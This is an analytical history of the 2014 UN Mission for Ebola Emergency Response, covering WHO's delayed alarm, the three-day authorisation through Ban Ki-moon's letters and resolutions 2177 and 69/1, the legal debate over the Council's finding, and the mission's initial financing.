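# The 2014 UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response as a precedent for rapid UN crisis bodies

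## The 2014 Ebola outbreak and the bodies responsible for responding

The United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was the UN's first emergency health mission. The UN set it up on 19 September 2014, at the height of an Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and closed it on 31 July 2015. Its staff worked from a headquarters in Accra, Ghana, and from offices in the affected countries. They tried to bring the UN's separate organisations into one operation to support their governments.

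The mission is of interest as a precedent because the UN built it from nothing during an emergency, when no existing body could direct the whole response. In *The Mission to Stop Ebola*, a study for the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, Lupel and Snyder (2017) add that the epidemic moved fast and cut across health, security and development, and that a UN mission covering a region instead of a single country was new. They also note that researchers had paid the mission far less attention than the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's specialised agency for health. Their institute had helped the UN with its official review of the mission, so they knew the subject closely but were not complete outsiders.

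### The disease and its spread

Ebola passes from person to person through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick with it or has died of it. Patients become more infectious as they get sicker, and a body carries the most virus shortly after death. People who nurse the sick or wash the dead for burial are therefore at greatest risk. In 2014 doctors had no proven vaccine or cure, but they could break the chains of infection by isolating patients, tracing everyone those patients had been in contact with, watching these contacts for 21 days (the longest that symptoms normally take to appear), and burying the dead safely.

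These measures work only if families cooperate by reporting their sick, naming their contacts and giving up customary funerals. The High-Level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises, which UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed in 2015, noted in *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016) that more than 365 new cases had links to a single traditional burial.

The first known victim was Emile Ouamouno, a two-year-old boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou, who died on 28 December 2013. He had probably caught the virus from a fruit bat. His sister, mother and grandmother died after him. The grandmother had sought treatment at the hospital in nearby Guéckédou, where health workers caught the disease and unknowingly carried it to other villages. A local team investigated the deaths at the end of January but failed to identify the cause. Guinea confirmed Ebola on 22 March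 2014, almost three months after the boy's death.

Few people outside the region were alarmed. Africa had seen 24 Ebola outbreaks between 1976 and 2012, most confined to one or two towns or villages, and the largest, in northern Uganda in 2000, had infected 425 people. The table gives the running totals of suspected and confirmed cases that WHO announced in 2014. The month-end figures come from the UN High-Level Panel, and the last row comes from the UN's *Facing the Crisis*, an official account of the response. All rows cover all three countries except March, which covers only Guinea.

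| 2014 | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 112 | 70 |
| End of April | 239 | 160 |
| End of May | 383 | 211 |
| End of June | 779 | 481 |
| End of July | 1,603 | 887 |
| End of August | 3,707 | 1,808 |
| Early September | 4,269 | 2,288 |

In spring the outbreak looked as if it might die down. On 19 May Guinea's health minister told WHO's member states that five of the country's six centres of intense transmission were coming under control. Then Sierra Leone reported its first confirmed cases. The virus reached Liberia's capital, Monrovia, in June and Sierra Leone's capital, Freetown, in July, and the total number of cases began to double every month.

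The true figures were higher than those reported. When a 20-bed treatment centre opened in Monrovia in August, more than 70 patients filled it at once, and the health authorities had not known about most of them. Families were hiding their sick, partly because early public messages had stressed that Ebola had no cure, which gave people little reason to hand relatives over to strangers in protective suits. By March 2016, when the United Nations (2016) published the Secretary-General's report on the mission's lessons, the toll stood at 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths, including the deaths of close to 500 health workers.

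### Who could have led the response

WHO was formally responsible for leading the response. Its constitution makes it "the directing and coordinating authority on international health work". Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, could send experts, issue medical guidance and declare a public health emergency of international concern (below, an international health emergency), then WHO's highest alert. She could not make anyone act on the alert. WHO may give emergency aid only if a government requests or accepts it. The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO issues its alerts, bind all its member states but carry no sanctions. During the epidemic, nearly a quarter of those states imposed travel and trade restrictions that WHO had not called for.

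Chan did not have full command of WHO either. The Director-General does not appoint WHO's regional directors, and under the 2014 rules the regional office led the response to any serious outbreak, with support from headquarters. For Ebola, this was the Regional Office for Africa. The United Nations High-Level Panel heard that for a time it was unclear who decided on team leaders and deployments.

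Secretary-General Ban also could not give Chan orders, because WHO is a specialised agency with its own budget and answers to its own assembly of member states, the World Health Assembly. He could only make requests, though these carried weight because he was head of the UN. Chan, in turn, could not give orders to UNICEF, the UN children's fund, or to the World Food Programme, which had the aircraft, warehouses and trucks that an epidemic response needs.

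The Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), the UN's standing coordinator of relief work, was part of the Secretariat, the UN staff who report to the Secretary-General. In wars and natural disasters it coordinates "clusters", groups of relief organisations that each handle one need, such as food or water, under a lead agency. OCHA can convene the clusters and press them to fill gaps, but the organisations in them keep their own chiefs and budgets. The system had a further drawback for an Ebola outbreak. WHO leads the health cluster, so activating the clusters would have brought in more help with food, water and transport but left the medical side with WHO.

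The Inter-Agency Standing Committee sits above the clusters and is where the heads of UN and non-UN relief organisations agree on how to handle a crisis. In 2014, the strongest step it could take was to declare a level-three emergency, its highest grade, which released extra staff, money and leadership. It worked by agreement and could not compel its members.

In each affected country, the local heads of UN organisations formed a country team, which formally worked under WHO's guidance during the outbreak. The teams redirected their existing programmes to Ebola, but no team had a remit beyond its own country, and the virus was spreading freely between countries. The UN Operations and Crisis Centre in New York had opened only in 2013, and Lupel and Snyder judge that it lacked the staff, analysis and oversight to run an operation on this scale.

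All of these bodies were there to support governments, but the governments had trouble deciding who was in charge of their own responses. Each of the three countries reassigned overall coordination at least once, and foreign responders were sometimes unsure which ministry's meetings to attend.

Responding to an epidemic requires both medical direction and logistics, but authority over them was split. An agency outside the Secretary-General's control held the medical authority, and organisations with no medical authority were responsible for most of the logistics. The UN had a routine for coordinating these organisations in familiar kinds of disaster, but the High-Level Panel found that it had none for a health crisis with effects well beyond health.

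### A health crisis or a wider one

For most of the summer, UN agencies disagreed about whether Ebola was only a health crisis or a broader one, which determined who had to respond. WHO treated it early on as a health crisis. According to Lupel and Snyder, WHO wanted help with logistics and command but did not conclude that the whole UN system had to respond. Other agencies thought the outbreak had clearly become more than a medical problem, but they did not offer to lead the response because the crisis had begun as an epidemic and they had no expertise in epidemics.

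Evidence grew every week that the outbreak was more than a medical problem. By August almost all health services in Monrovia had shut down, including those for malaria and childbirth. Schools closed, which kept up to five million children at home. There were reports of food shortages, lost jobs and harsh quarantines. Chan herself said on 1 August that the outbreak was a social problem as well as a medical one.

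The Standing Committee discussed the question that month, when Chan first briefed its members on Ebola. They concluded that WHO should lead because it was the lead agency for health, and they did not declare a level-three emergency then or later. Several factors contributed to this outcome. WHO had not raised the matter with the agency heads earlier, which had reinforced the impression that Ebola was a medical problem that medical experts were handling. The number of infected people was still small compared with the millions affected by other crises. Relief organisations were also already stretched by level-three emergencies in the Central African Republic, Iraq, South Sudan and Syria. According to the United Nations lessons-learned report, their chiefs therefore debated whether they could take on an epidemic at all.

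The caseload argument was the weakest of these. In an epidemic that doubles every month, the current number of cases is a poor guide to how many people will need help by the time it arrives. Such a count is a fair measure of need after an earthquake, when the damage is already done.

Supporters of a level-three declaration argued that it would have strengthened the leadership of the country teams and freed OCHA to deal with food, schooling and other needs while WHO dealt with the disease. Sceptics replied that the cluster system was a means of coordination among equals, whereas an outbreak on this scale needed someone with the authority to give orders. The two positions are largely compatible, because a declaration would have brought in people and money months sooner but would not have put anyone in command.

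Terminology made matters worse. The High-Level Panel counted four separate scales for grading emergencies, three of them WHO's own, and found that health and relief workers misunderstood each other's scales. The top grade on WHO's internal scale was called level three, the same name the Standing Committee used for a different grade. Chan declared WHO's level three soon after 27 June according to WHO, or on 24 July according to a timeline in the magazine Limn. The declaration mobilised WHO but had no effect on the Standing Committee.

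### WHO's slow alarm

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international health emergency, the one alert that every government would recognise, on 8 August, four and a half months after Guinea confirmed the virus. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity running many of the treatment centres, gave the loudest warnings during that time. In the third week of June it declared the outbreak out of control and called for massive resources; for the first time, it could no longer meet its patients' needs. On 31 July its president, Joanne Liu, urged WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, to declare a global health emergency.

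In July 2015, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts who reviewed WHO's conduct at the request of its member states, reported that experienced WHO staff at headquarters and in the African office had also warned how serious the situation was. The panel found that either the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not understand their significance.

WHO (2015) defended itself by pointing to what it had done in those months. Its first international team left for Guinea on 28 March. On 8 April its officials told reporters that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had ever faced, and by 5 May it had deployed 112 experts. On 23 June the steering committee of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, the pool of institutions that lends WHO its outbreak specialists, asked WHO to lead more forcefully. Chan took personal charge after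 the message reached her on 27 June. WHO did act and speak publicly, but few people acted on the April warning, and a week later the regional director for Africa weakened it by telling health ministers he was hopeful of containing the epidemic shortly.

The two panels largely agree on the reasons for the delay. The data were poor. In mid-April the authorities in Guinea were reportedly monitoring only 67 of 390 known contacts of patients, and one country reported only laboratory-confirmed cases, so the spring lull was partly an illusion. WHO was also short of people and money. Its spending on preparedness, surveillance and outbreak response had fallen from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, and its African office had cut its trained emergency specialists from twelve to three. Its staff were used to setting standards and advising ministries, and had much less practice running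 large field operations.

Politics mattered at least as much. National authorities played the outbreak down at first because they feared for trade and investment, and some asked WHO for help without a public declaration. WHO's leaders hesitated, even though the Regulations require WHO only to consult an affected country and give that country no veto. According to the United Nations High-Level Panel, senior officials reportedly warned Chan in internal papers that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act" and might damage cooperation. They also remembered 2009, when critics had attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over an influenza strain that turned out to be mild for most people. The Regulations also provided no intermediate step between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing.

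WHO also gave a technical reason for the delay. It argued that the three countries had behaved like a single epidemic zone, with little sign that the virus would spread outside it, until a sick passenger flew from Liberia to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, on 20 July. This argument is hard to reconcile with the Regulations, which define an international health emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Liberia had confirmed its first two cases by the end of March, so Chan had grounds under that definition to convene her expert committee in the spring. The High-Level Panel concluded that the declaration could have come earlier with stronger leadership from her.

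It is less certain how much an earlier declaration would have achieved by itself. It would have warned governments, but WHO would still have had three emergency specialists in its African office and would still have needed to raise new money for each outbreak.

### From the alert to the crisis mechanism

The Lagos case prompted the Emergency Committee, the outside experts who advise the Director-General under the Regulations, to meet by teleconference on 6 and 7 August. The members agreed unanimously that the outbreak qualified as an international health emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August, by which time more than 1,600 people had caught the disease. Governments and donors began to promise more help, but the money often took weeks to arrive. The committee also advised screening travellers leaving the affected countries and opposed bans on travel and trade, but more than 40 governments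 disregarded this advice in some way.

The alert put no one in charge. On 12 August Ban appointed David Nabarro, a British doctor, as Senior UN System Coordinator for Ebola, to coordinate the UN's many contributions. A day later Ban brought the heads of the UN's organisations together in New York. The outbreak had grown far beyond the health crisis of the spring, and Chan told them that more than a million people needed material support every day, including food.

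On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone jointly appealed to the UN to coordinate international support for the response their governments were leading. Four weeks earlier they had met Chan in Conakry, the Guinean capital, and promised, among other things, to seal off the border region with soldiers and police. The appeal went much further. Nobody could now call a large international operation an intrusion, an obstacle that had troubled WHO since March. By 3 September Chan and Nabarro were telling reporters in Washington that they could stop the outbreak in six to nine months, but only with a "massive" global effort, according to WHO's *UN senior leaders outline needs for global Ebola response* (2014).

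On 8 September, according to his office, Ban activated the UN's mechanism for managing a system-wide crisis. He instructed the heads of all agencies and departments to give Ebola top priority and named Anthony Banbury, a veteran American UN official, as Deputy Ebola Coordinator and Operation Crisis Manager. The Nigerian outlet Sundiata Post, in *UN Secretary-General appoints deputy Ebola coordinator*, reported that Banbury would bring the work of the UN, its member states and private relief organisations onto a single platform, and that his post was attached to the Operations and Crisis Centre, then little more than a year old. Banbury was instructed to work closely with Nabarro and Chan. He and Nabarro answered to the Secretary-General, while Chan, who held the medical authority, answered to the World Health Assembly.

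## How the mission was authorised in three days

By mid-September 2014 the UN had a coordinator for Ebola, a crisis manager and an operations centre in New York, but no organisation in West Africa that could run the response. It authorised one in three days. On 17 September Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wrote to the General Assembly and the Security Council to say he had decided to set up a mission. The Council adopted resolution 2177 on the epidemic on 18 September, and the Assembly adopted resolution 69/1 in support of the mission on 19 September.

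Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon decided to create UNMEER himself, and the General Assembly backed the decision and asked him to carry it out. People often credit Security Council resolution 2177 with creating the mission, but the text does not name UNMEER or instruct anyone to set up a mission. This matters to anyone who wants to set up a similar mission, because any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a Council resolution but not a decision by the Secretary-General or a vote in the Assembly.

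### The letters of 17 September

Ban sent the same text to the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), he wrote that he had "decided to establish a United Nations Mission" after consulting Chan and Nabarro. He asked member states for support without asking their permission, and promised to seek the Assembly's approval only for resources.

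The table sets out the design in the letters.

| Part of the design | Content |
|---|---|
| One objective | Work with others to stop the outbreak |
| Five priorities | Halt the spread; treat patients; keep essential services running; keep the countries stable; keep Ebola out of countries that did not have it |
| Six principles | Strengthen governments' leadership; have a rapid effect on the ground; coordinate closely with those outside the UN; fit the response to each country; confirm WHO's lead on all health matters; set benchmarks for the handover after the emergency and leave stronger systems behind |
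| Twelve critical actions | Finding patients and tracing contacts; care and infection control; safe and dignified burial; medical care for responders; food; basic health services; cash for health workers; economic protection and recovery; supplies and equipment; transport and fuel; mobilising communities; public messaging |

Nabarro had drawn up the twelve actions after talks with the affected governments and others. Fewer than half are medical, and the rest concern food, money, transport and persuasion. None of the twelve concerns countries without Ebola, although keeping the virus out of those countries was one of the five priorities. Ban promised in a separate paragraph that the mission would help them prepare.

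The letters also set out a chain of command. Ban would appoint a Special Representative, after consulting Chan, to head the mission and report directly to him. WHO would nominate a senior health official to join the mission's leadership. The headquarters would be in the region but outside the three worst-affected countries, each of which would have an office run by an Ebola Crisis Manager. Nabarro would remain in charge of overall strategy and of raising political support and money worldwide. The mission would buy and distribute supplies centrally, using a World Food Programme depot in Accra, and would collect information on the epidemic and on gaps in the response.

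Some of these promises conflicted. The mission was to "lead the response at the operational level", but governments were to lead in their own countries and WHO was to lead on all health matters. Ban reported that the heads of the UN's organisations had all agreed on the importance of working together under the mission's leadership. He needed that agreement because he still could not give orders to the specialised agencies.

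Ban also promised to disband the mission once Ebola no longer posed a grave threat to people in the infected countries. He set no end date or threshold for the number of cases, and he did not say who would judge whether the threat had passed. By contrast, when the Council extended its peacekeeping mission in Liberia that same week, it set an end date of 31 December. An open-ended promise suited an epidemic whose course nobody could forecast, but it left the decision to close the mission largely with the Secretary-General.

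### The Secretary-General's power and its limits

Ban cited no article of the UN Charter in his letters, but his authority came from his office as Secretary-General. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer, and Article 101 has him appoint its staff under rules set by the General Assembly. Together, these articles let him organise the Secretariat, which includes opening an office, choosing its head and placing it in any country that agrees to host it. Ban wrote that he intended to make "maximum use of the authority provided to me", particularly over staffing.

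Article 98 of the UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the Assembly and the Council entrust to him, which strengthened Ban's position once the Assembly had asked him to go ahead. Article 99 only allows him to bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. In 2005 Ban's predecessor, Kofi Annan, said he was ready to use this power in an overwhelming outbreak of infectious disease. Ban did not invoke it in the letters and did not need to, because the United States had already called for a Council meeting.

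Secretaries-General had used their administrative powers in this way before. Annan set up the UN Office for West Africa in 2001 by writing to the Council about his intention and receiving a reply. But that was a small political office. UNMEER was larger and was neither a political mission nor a peacekeeping operation, and Ban wanted it to direct the work of organisations that did not report to him.

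The Assembly's control over money was the firmest limit on what Ban could do alone. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, it approves the UN's budget and decides how much each member state must pay. Ban could announce a mission, name its leaders and reassign existing staff, but he could not oblige states to finance it. He promised the Assembly a detailed report on the resources required and said he would open a trust fund for voluntary contributions. If the Assembly had refused the money, the mission would have had to rely on donations and reassigned staff. The Assembly voted on the budget separately, after the three days were over.

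### What the Security Council determined and requested

The United States initiated the resolution on the epidemic. It held the Council's rotating presidency in September, and its ambassador, Samantha Power, had suggested an emergency meeting on Ebola during talks on Liberia the week before negotiations began. Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiations. American diplomats circulated a first draft late on Monday 15 September. Council members held one round of negotiations the next day, and the Americans and Russians then talked separately. On Wednesday afternoon the draft went "under silence", meaning it would stand unless a member objected before a deadline.

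The Russians had doubts about calling the situation a threat to international peace and security, which the negotiators addressed by adding two words. The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" constituted such a threat. This limited the finding to one epidemic, at one scale and on one continent, rather than extending it to Ebola or epidemics in general.

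Council members based the finding on the risk to order in countries that had recently come out of civil war. They declared that the outbreak was undermining stability and, "unless contained", could lead to more unrest and a worse political and security climate. Unrest had already broken out in Liberia, where protesters took over an isolation centre in Monrovia on 16 August and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. Security forces used tear gas and live ammunition in clashes with residents, and a boy died. In September Karin Landgren, the UN's chief representative in Liberia, called the epidemic the country's gravest threat since the war.

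The Security Council had adopted two earlier resolutions on a health crisis, both on HIV/AIDS, in 2000 and 2011. Its 2014 resolution on Ebola was the first to determine that an outbreak of disease was itself a threat to peace.

The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) contains the full text and a summary of the five-hour meeting, at which the vote was unanimous. The Council asked for several kinds of help:

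- It encouraged Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone to speed up national arrangements for diagnosing and isolating patients, informing the public and managing their shared borders.
- It called on all states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the three countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them.
- It called for field hospitals, laboratories, trained staff, aircraft and medical evacuation for responders.
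- It asked Ban to set up a communications platform with existing UN resources and to help ensure that all relevant UN bodies accelerated their work.

The last request comes closest to a mandate for a mission, but it does not create one. The Council also specified that UN bodies should act "in accordance with their respective mandates", which left WHO's independence intact. In the preamble it praised the appointments of Nabarro and Banbury and the UN's crisis mechanism, which it said had been running since 5 September (Ban gave the date as 8 September in his letters). The Council did not mention UNMEER, perhaps because the first American draft was already two days old when Ban signed his letters.

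The mistaken account probably comes from this meeting. Ban announced the mission in his opening statement, and most of the roughly 45 people who spoke after the vote approved of the mission. A reader of the coverage could easily have concluded that they had voted for it.

Reports also differ on how many states co-sponsored the resolution. Power told the meeting that there were 130, more than for any earlier Council resolution, and journalists repeated her figure, as *U.N. Security Council Declares Ebola Threatens International Security*, a press digest by the health-policy organisation KFF, shows. The Global Observatory, an online magazine of the International Peace Institute, gave 134. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2014), reissued for technical reasons on 19 September, also names 134 states, so Power may have been using a round number or an earlier count. The list includes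 all fifteen Council members, including the five with a veto. It does not include Cuba or Indonesia, although both spoke in favour of the mission in the Assembly the day after the Council met.

### Whether resolution 2177 binds anyone

Chapter VII of the Charter contains the Council's enforcement powers. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. It may then make recommendations, impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. When it intends to coerce, it normally writes that it is "acting under Chapter VII". Resolution 2177 does not contain those words, and Security Council Report said the draft was not under Chapter VII. But the Council used the language of Article 39 when it determined that a threat existed, and lawyers have interpreted the resolution differently.

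Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, treats the determination as an Article 39 finding, which in his view activated the Council's most powerful tool. Frau (2016), in *Law as an Antidote*, also places the resolution under Chapter VII but criticises the Council for taking no effective legal measures. Pavone, in *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security*, argues that the Council took no binding decision and only recommended provisional measures under Article 40, which is meant to stop a situation from getting worse.

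The dispute is mostly about the label, because states acquired no new duties on any of the three readings. Article 39 allows the Council to find a threat and then only make recommendations. This fits the text better than Pavone's Article 40, which is about calling on the "parties concerned" in a situation, since an epidemic has no parties in that sense.

The wording of resolution 2177 suggests that it did not bind states. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice advised that whether a Council resolution binds depends on its language and context as well as on the Charter articles behind it. In resolution 2177 the Council "encourages", "calls on", "urges", "requests" and "commends". It "decides" only once, in the last paragraph, to keep the matter on its agenda. It also urged states to follow WHO's temporary recommendations on Ebola, but these are only advice under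 the International Health Regulations. A government that kept its border closed after 18 September therefore ignored the Council but did not break any Council decision. The requests to Secretary-General Ban carried more weight, since Article 98 of the Charter obliges him to perform the tasks the Council gives him.

The finding had a firm legal basis. In *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, Wilson points out that Article 39 does not require an armed attack, a military threat or even a dispute. He argues that the Council has wide discretion in applying the article, and that a determination would exceed its powers only in extreme cases. The Council had previously found threats to peace in human rights abuses, the overthrow of elected governments and terrorism.

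### The Assembly's endorsement

On 18 September, without waiting for the Council, the Assembly's president, Sam Kutesa of Uganda, sent Ban's letter and a draft resolution to every delegation and asked them to adopt it the next day. The draft (UN General Assembly, 2014) mentions the Council's 15 September resolution on Liberia but not resolution 2177, so its drafters must have finished it before the Council voted on 2177. The Assembly added a reference to 2177 before adopting the text. This sequence is further evidence that the mission did not depend on resolution 2177.

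The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), has three operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "welcomes the intention" of the Secretary-General to establish UNMEER. In the second, it asks him to take the measures necessary for "the prompt execution of his intention" and to submit a detailed report. In the third, it calls on all member states and the UN system to fully support the mission.

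The Assembly could have created the mission itself, because Article 22 lets it establish subsidiary bodies. Instead, it welcomed Ban's intention to do so, endorsing a decision he had already taken. The resolution's second paragraph had more legal effect. It gave Ban a request from the principal UN organ that controlled the budget, so he no longer had to rely on his administrative powers alone. The third paragraph was an appeal, since the Assembly can recommend action to governments and WHO but could not order them to follow the mission's lead.

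The vote also addressed an objection about which body should decide. In the Council debate, Colombia's representative had argued that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the Assembly should settle who had the authority to deal with it. Argentina's ambassador, María Cristina Perceval, wanted the Assembly to take responsibility for responding to Ban's proposal. Both countries had co-sponsored resolution 2177, so they accepted that the Council could speak on the crisis, but they did not want it to lead the response. On 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution*, Perceval welcomed the outcome and called the Assembly the most representative body. The text passed unanimously, without the usual referral to a committee.

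### Why three days were enough

On 29 August, the presidents of the three affected countries appealed for a coordinated response and a UN resolution. They also complained that cancelled flights and closed borders amounted to "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos". The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014) forwarded their appeal to the Council in the week of the vote. The presidents had therefore already consented to outsiders coming in, which is often the hardest issue to settle for a UN operation.

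Delegates also had a finished plan to consider. In a roadmap published on 28 August, WHO had assumed 20,000 cases and a cost of $490 million for the first six months. By 16 September it had conceded that 20,000 was probably too low and raised its cost estimate to $1 billion. Nabarro had visited most of the affected countries twice and had his twelve actions ready. Member states could therefore approve a plan in one sitting instead of writing one together, which would probably have taken weeks.

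None of the Security Council's five permanent members tried to block the mission, and none had an ally to protect or a rival to oppose in the epidemic. The United States had just promised 3,000 troops and 17 treatment centres for Liberia, Britain was providing 700 treatment beds for Sierra Leone, and China and Russia were also sending help. Legally, only resolution 2177 needed the permanent members' agreement. If one of them had vetoed it, Ban could still have set up the mission and the General Assembly could still have funded it by a two-thirds majority. But a mission opposed by the United States or Britain would have been weak, because much of what it was supposed to coordinate belonged to those two governments.

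Finally, nobody had to negotiate a treaty or a statute. Ban proposed a temporary part of the Secretariat with no powers over states, so parliaments had nothing to ratify. This made the mission quicker to authorise but limited its authority. A duty to keep borders open, or real command over WHO and the other specialised agencies, would have required governments to accept new obligations, and he asked for neither. The mission therefore began by relying on voluntary cooperation, which proved a weakness once it tried to direct others.

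The three days cover only the formal steps. Ban wrote his letters almost six months after Guinea confirmed the virus and 19 days after the presidents' appeal. Cases were doubling about every three weeks, so the epidemic nearly doubled in those 19 days. Half of the 4,985 cases that WHO had counted by 16 September dated from the previous three weeks. Nabarro told the Council that the response had to become 20 times larger to get ahead of the disease. The newly authorised mission had no staff in the field and so had not yet added to that response. Ban hoped to have an advance team there by the end of the month.

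### The dispute over treating disease as a security threat

Supporters of the Security Council's involvement wanted it to persuade governments that WHO could not. On the day of the vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey argued in the O'Neill Institute's *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014) that the Council should act without authorising force. They wrote that it could call on states to send doctors, nurses and epidemiologists, as well as peacekeepers to protect civilians and health workers. They could cite Liberia's defence minister, Brownie Samukai, who had told the Council that his country's national existence was "seriously threatened".

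According to *Ebola: A Crisis in Global Health Leadership*, an article from Georgetown University's law school, the resolution raised the epidemic's political profile in a way that WHO could not. Power had asked delegations to come with specific offers, and many did. Germany allocated another €5 million that day, and Malaysia had 20.9 million medical gloves ready to ship. President Obama and Power also telephoned heads of state to ask for pledges.

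It is less clear how much of the aid resulted from the resolution itself. The largest promises, from the United States and Britain, came before the vote, as did Cuba's offer of 165 doctors and nurses. Governments that had already committed themselves seem to have used the Council to bring others in. The resolution's appeal against travel restrictions may have helped keep some commercial flights going, which health workers and supplies needed. But Ghana had already allowed the UN to resume its air shuttle between Monrovia and Accra, and many governments kept their restrictions even though both WHO and the Council opposed them.

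Some critics thought the Council had done too little. Pavone grants that the Council won attention and resources for Ebola but finds its resolution much less revolutionary than many scholars had believed. The Georgetown article criticises the resolution for leaving states' exact duties unclear and calls for the Council to be ready to adopt a second, binding one. Binding duties might have kept more borders open, but they would have been much harder to agree in three days, since the Russians had hesitated even over the word "threat".

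A deeper objection is that treating disease as a security threat, which scholars call "securitisation", distorts health policy. The Council is most likely to notice diseases that could reach rich countries. Malaria killed hundreds of thousands of people in Africa in 2014, but the Council adopted no resolution on it. Money raised in the name of security tends to go to surveillance and vaccines for feared infections, while ordinary clinics, whose weakness had let Ebola spread, remain short of funds. The Council is also unreliable on health because any permanent member can block it. Six years later, Murphy asked whether it would act on COVID-19 at all.

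The label can also encourage governments to treat the sick as a danger to be contained by force. The quarantine at West Point shows the risk, because soldiers around a neighbourhood give families one more reason to hide their sick. Frau adds that the international bodies involved left the human right to health out of their response. The criticism about force hardly applies to the Council in this case. The quarantine came a month before the resolution, in which the Council asked for public education, medical staff and open borders and authorised no coercion. The greater worry is how another Council might use the same finding.

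UNMEER did not need Ebola to be labelled a threat to peace and security. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) describes the response as a convergence of public health with peace and security, and Ban's letters fit that description because he listed security as one of several dimensions of the crisis. The Assembly was more reserved in resolution 69/1, which called Ebola a "public health crisis" and mentioned resolution 2177 only at the end of the preamble, but it still gave the mission its full support.

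## How the mission was paid for

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon gave the General Assembly no cost estimate when it endorsed UNMEER on 19 September 2014, although the Assembly's rules call for one. Member states eventually paid $79.8 million for the mission and the Special Envoy's office through their compulsory UN dues, less than half of what Ban requested in November 2014. Donors voluntarily financed other parts of the response, some through a UN trust fund.

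### The budget procedure

A new UN body normally gets money from the regular budget in four steps. The Secretary-General sends the General Assembly an estimate. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small group of experts elected by the Assembly, questions his officials and recommends a sum. The Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, then negotiates a draft resolution, and the Assembly adopts it.

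The Secretariat bills each member state for its share, called an assessed contribution, which members are obliged to pay. The shares are based on capacity to pay. In October 2014, according to the United Nations, no state paid more than 22 per cent of the regular budget, and the least developed countries paid at most 0.01 per cent each. At those rates, the United States owed about $23 million of the $104.6 million that the Assembly assessed for the mission that December, while Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone owed no more than about $10,500 each.

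A full budget can take months to prepare. Before approving one, the Assembly can grant a commitment authority, which is permission to sign contracts and spend up to a set limit. The UN can pay the first bills from cash it already holds, including a reserve called the Working Capital Fund, and collect from member states afterwards. The Secretary-General also has standing permission to commit money for small unforeseen costs. Ban used it to commit $2 million to UNMEER before the end of September.

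### The first $49.9 million

Ban's first request, which the United Nations dates to 24 September, was for a commitment authority of $49,943,600. It was meant to cover the mission and the office of David Nabarro, the Special Envoy on Ebola, until 31 December. Ban planned 283 positions, including 93 at the headquarters in Accra and 52 in each of the three affected countries. The rest of the request was rough, with more than a third of the money, $17.5 million, listed under "other supplies, services and equipment".

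In a United Nations (2014) report of 30 September, the Advisory Committee noted that the Secretariat had been unable to analyse its needs thoroughly because the matter was urgent and planning was still under way. It recommended the full amount anyway. It also advised Ban to rely on borrowed staff until he knew how long the mission would last, and warned that this advice would not bind the Committee when it reviewed the detailed budget or similar requests for other missions.

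The Fifth Committee took up the request on 3 October. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2014) shows that most of the speakers on the mission accepted the sum but were uneasy about what it would pay for. Kodjovi Dosseh of Togo, speaking for the African states, said that agreeing to the money did not mean approving the mission's structure, and he did not want the money spent on a top-heavy administration. The European Union's representative accepted that Ban could not yet provide detailed proposals but expected them soon.

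Susana Malcorra, Ban's chief of staff, replied that in a crisis of this size the danger was failing to stop the outbreak rather than duplicating other people's work. According to the United Nations' *Budget Committee Adopts Work Programme of Current Session*, she added that the mission was more likely to run short of resources, but the mission spent far less than Ban later requested.

The Fifth Committee approved the $49.9 million by consensus on 7 October. The Assembly adopted the decision as resolution 69/3 on 9 October, 20 days after it had endorsed the mission. In the resolution it reserved its position on the mission's structure, staffing and place in the budget.

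### The request for $189.6 million

On 17 November Ban submitted a full budget, now asking for $189.6 million and 376 positions to run the mission and Nabarro's office until the end of 2015. When the Fifth Committee discussed it on 18 December, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, who chaired the Advisory Committee, told delegates that they had too little information for an informed decision. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2015), he objected that the plan resembled one for a long-term field operation, although the mission's targets covered periods of 30, 60 and 90 days. He also said that too many posts were in Accra, far from the patients, and that the three country offices had identical staffing even though conditions differed between the countries.

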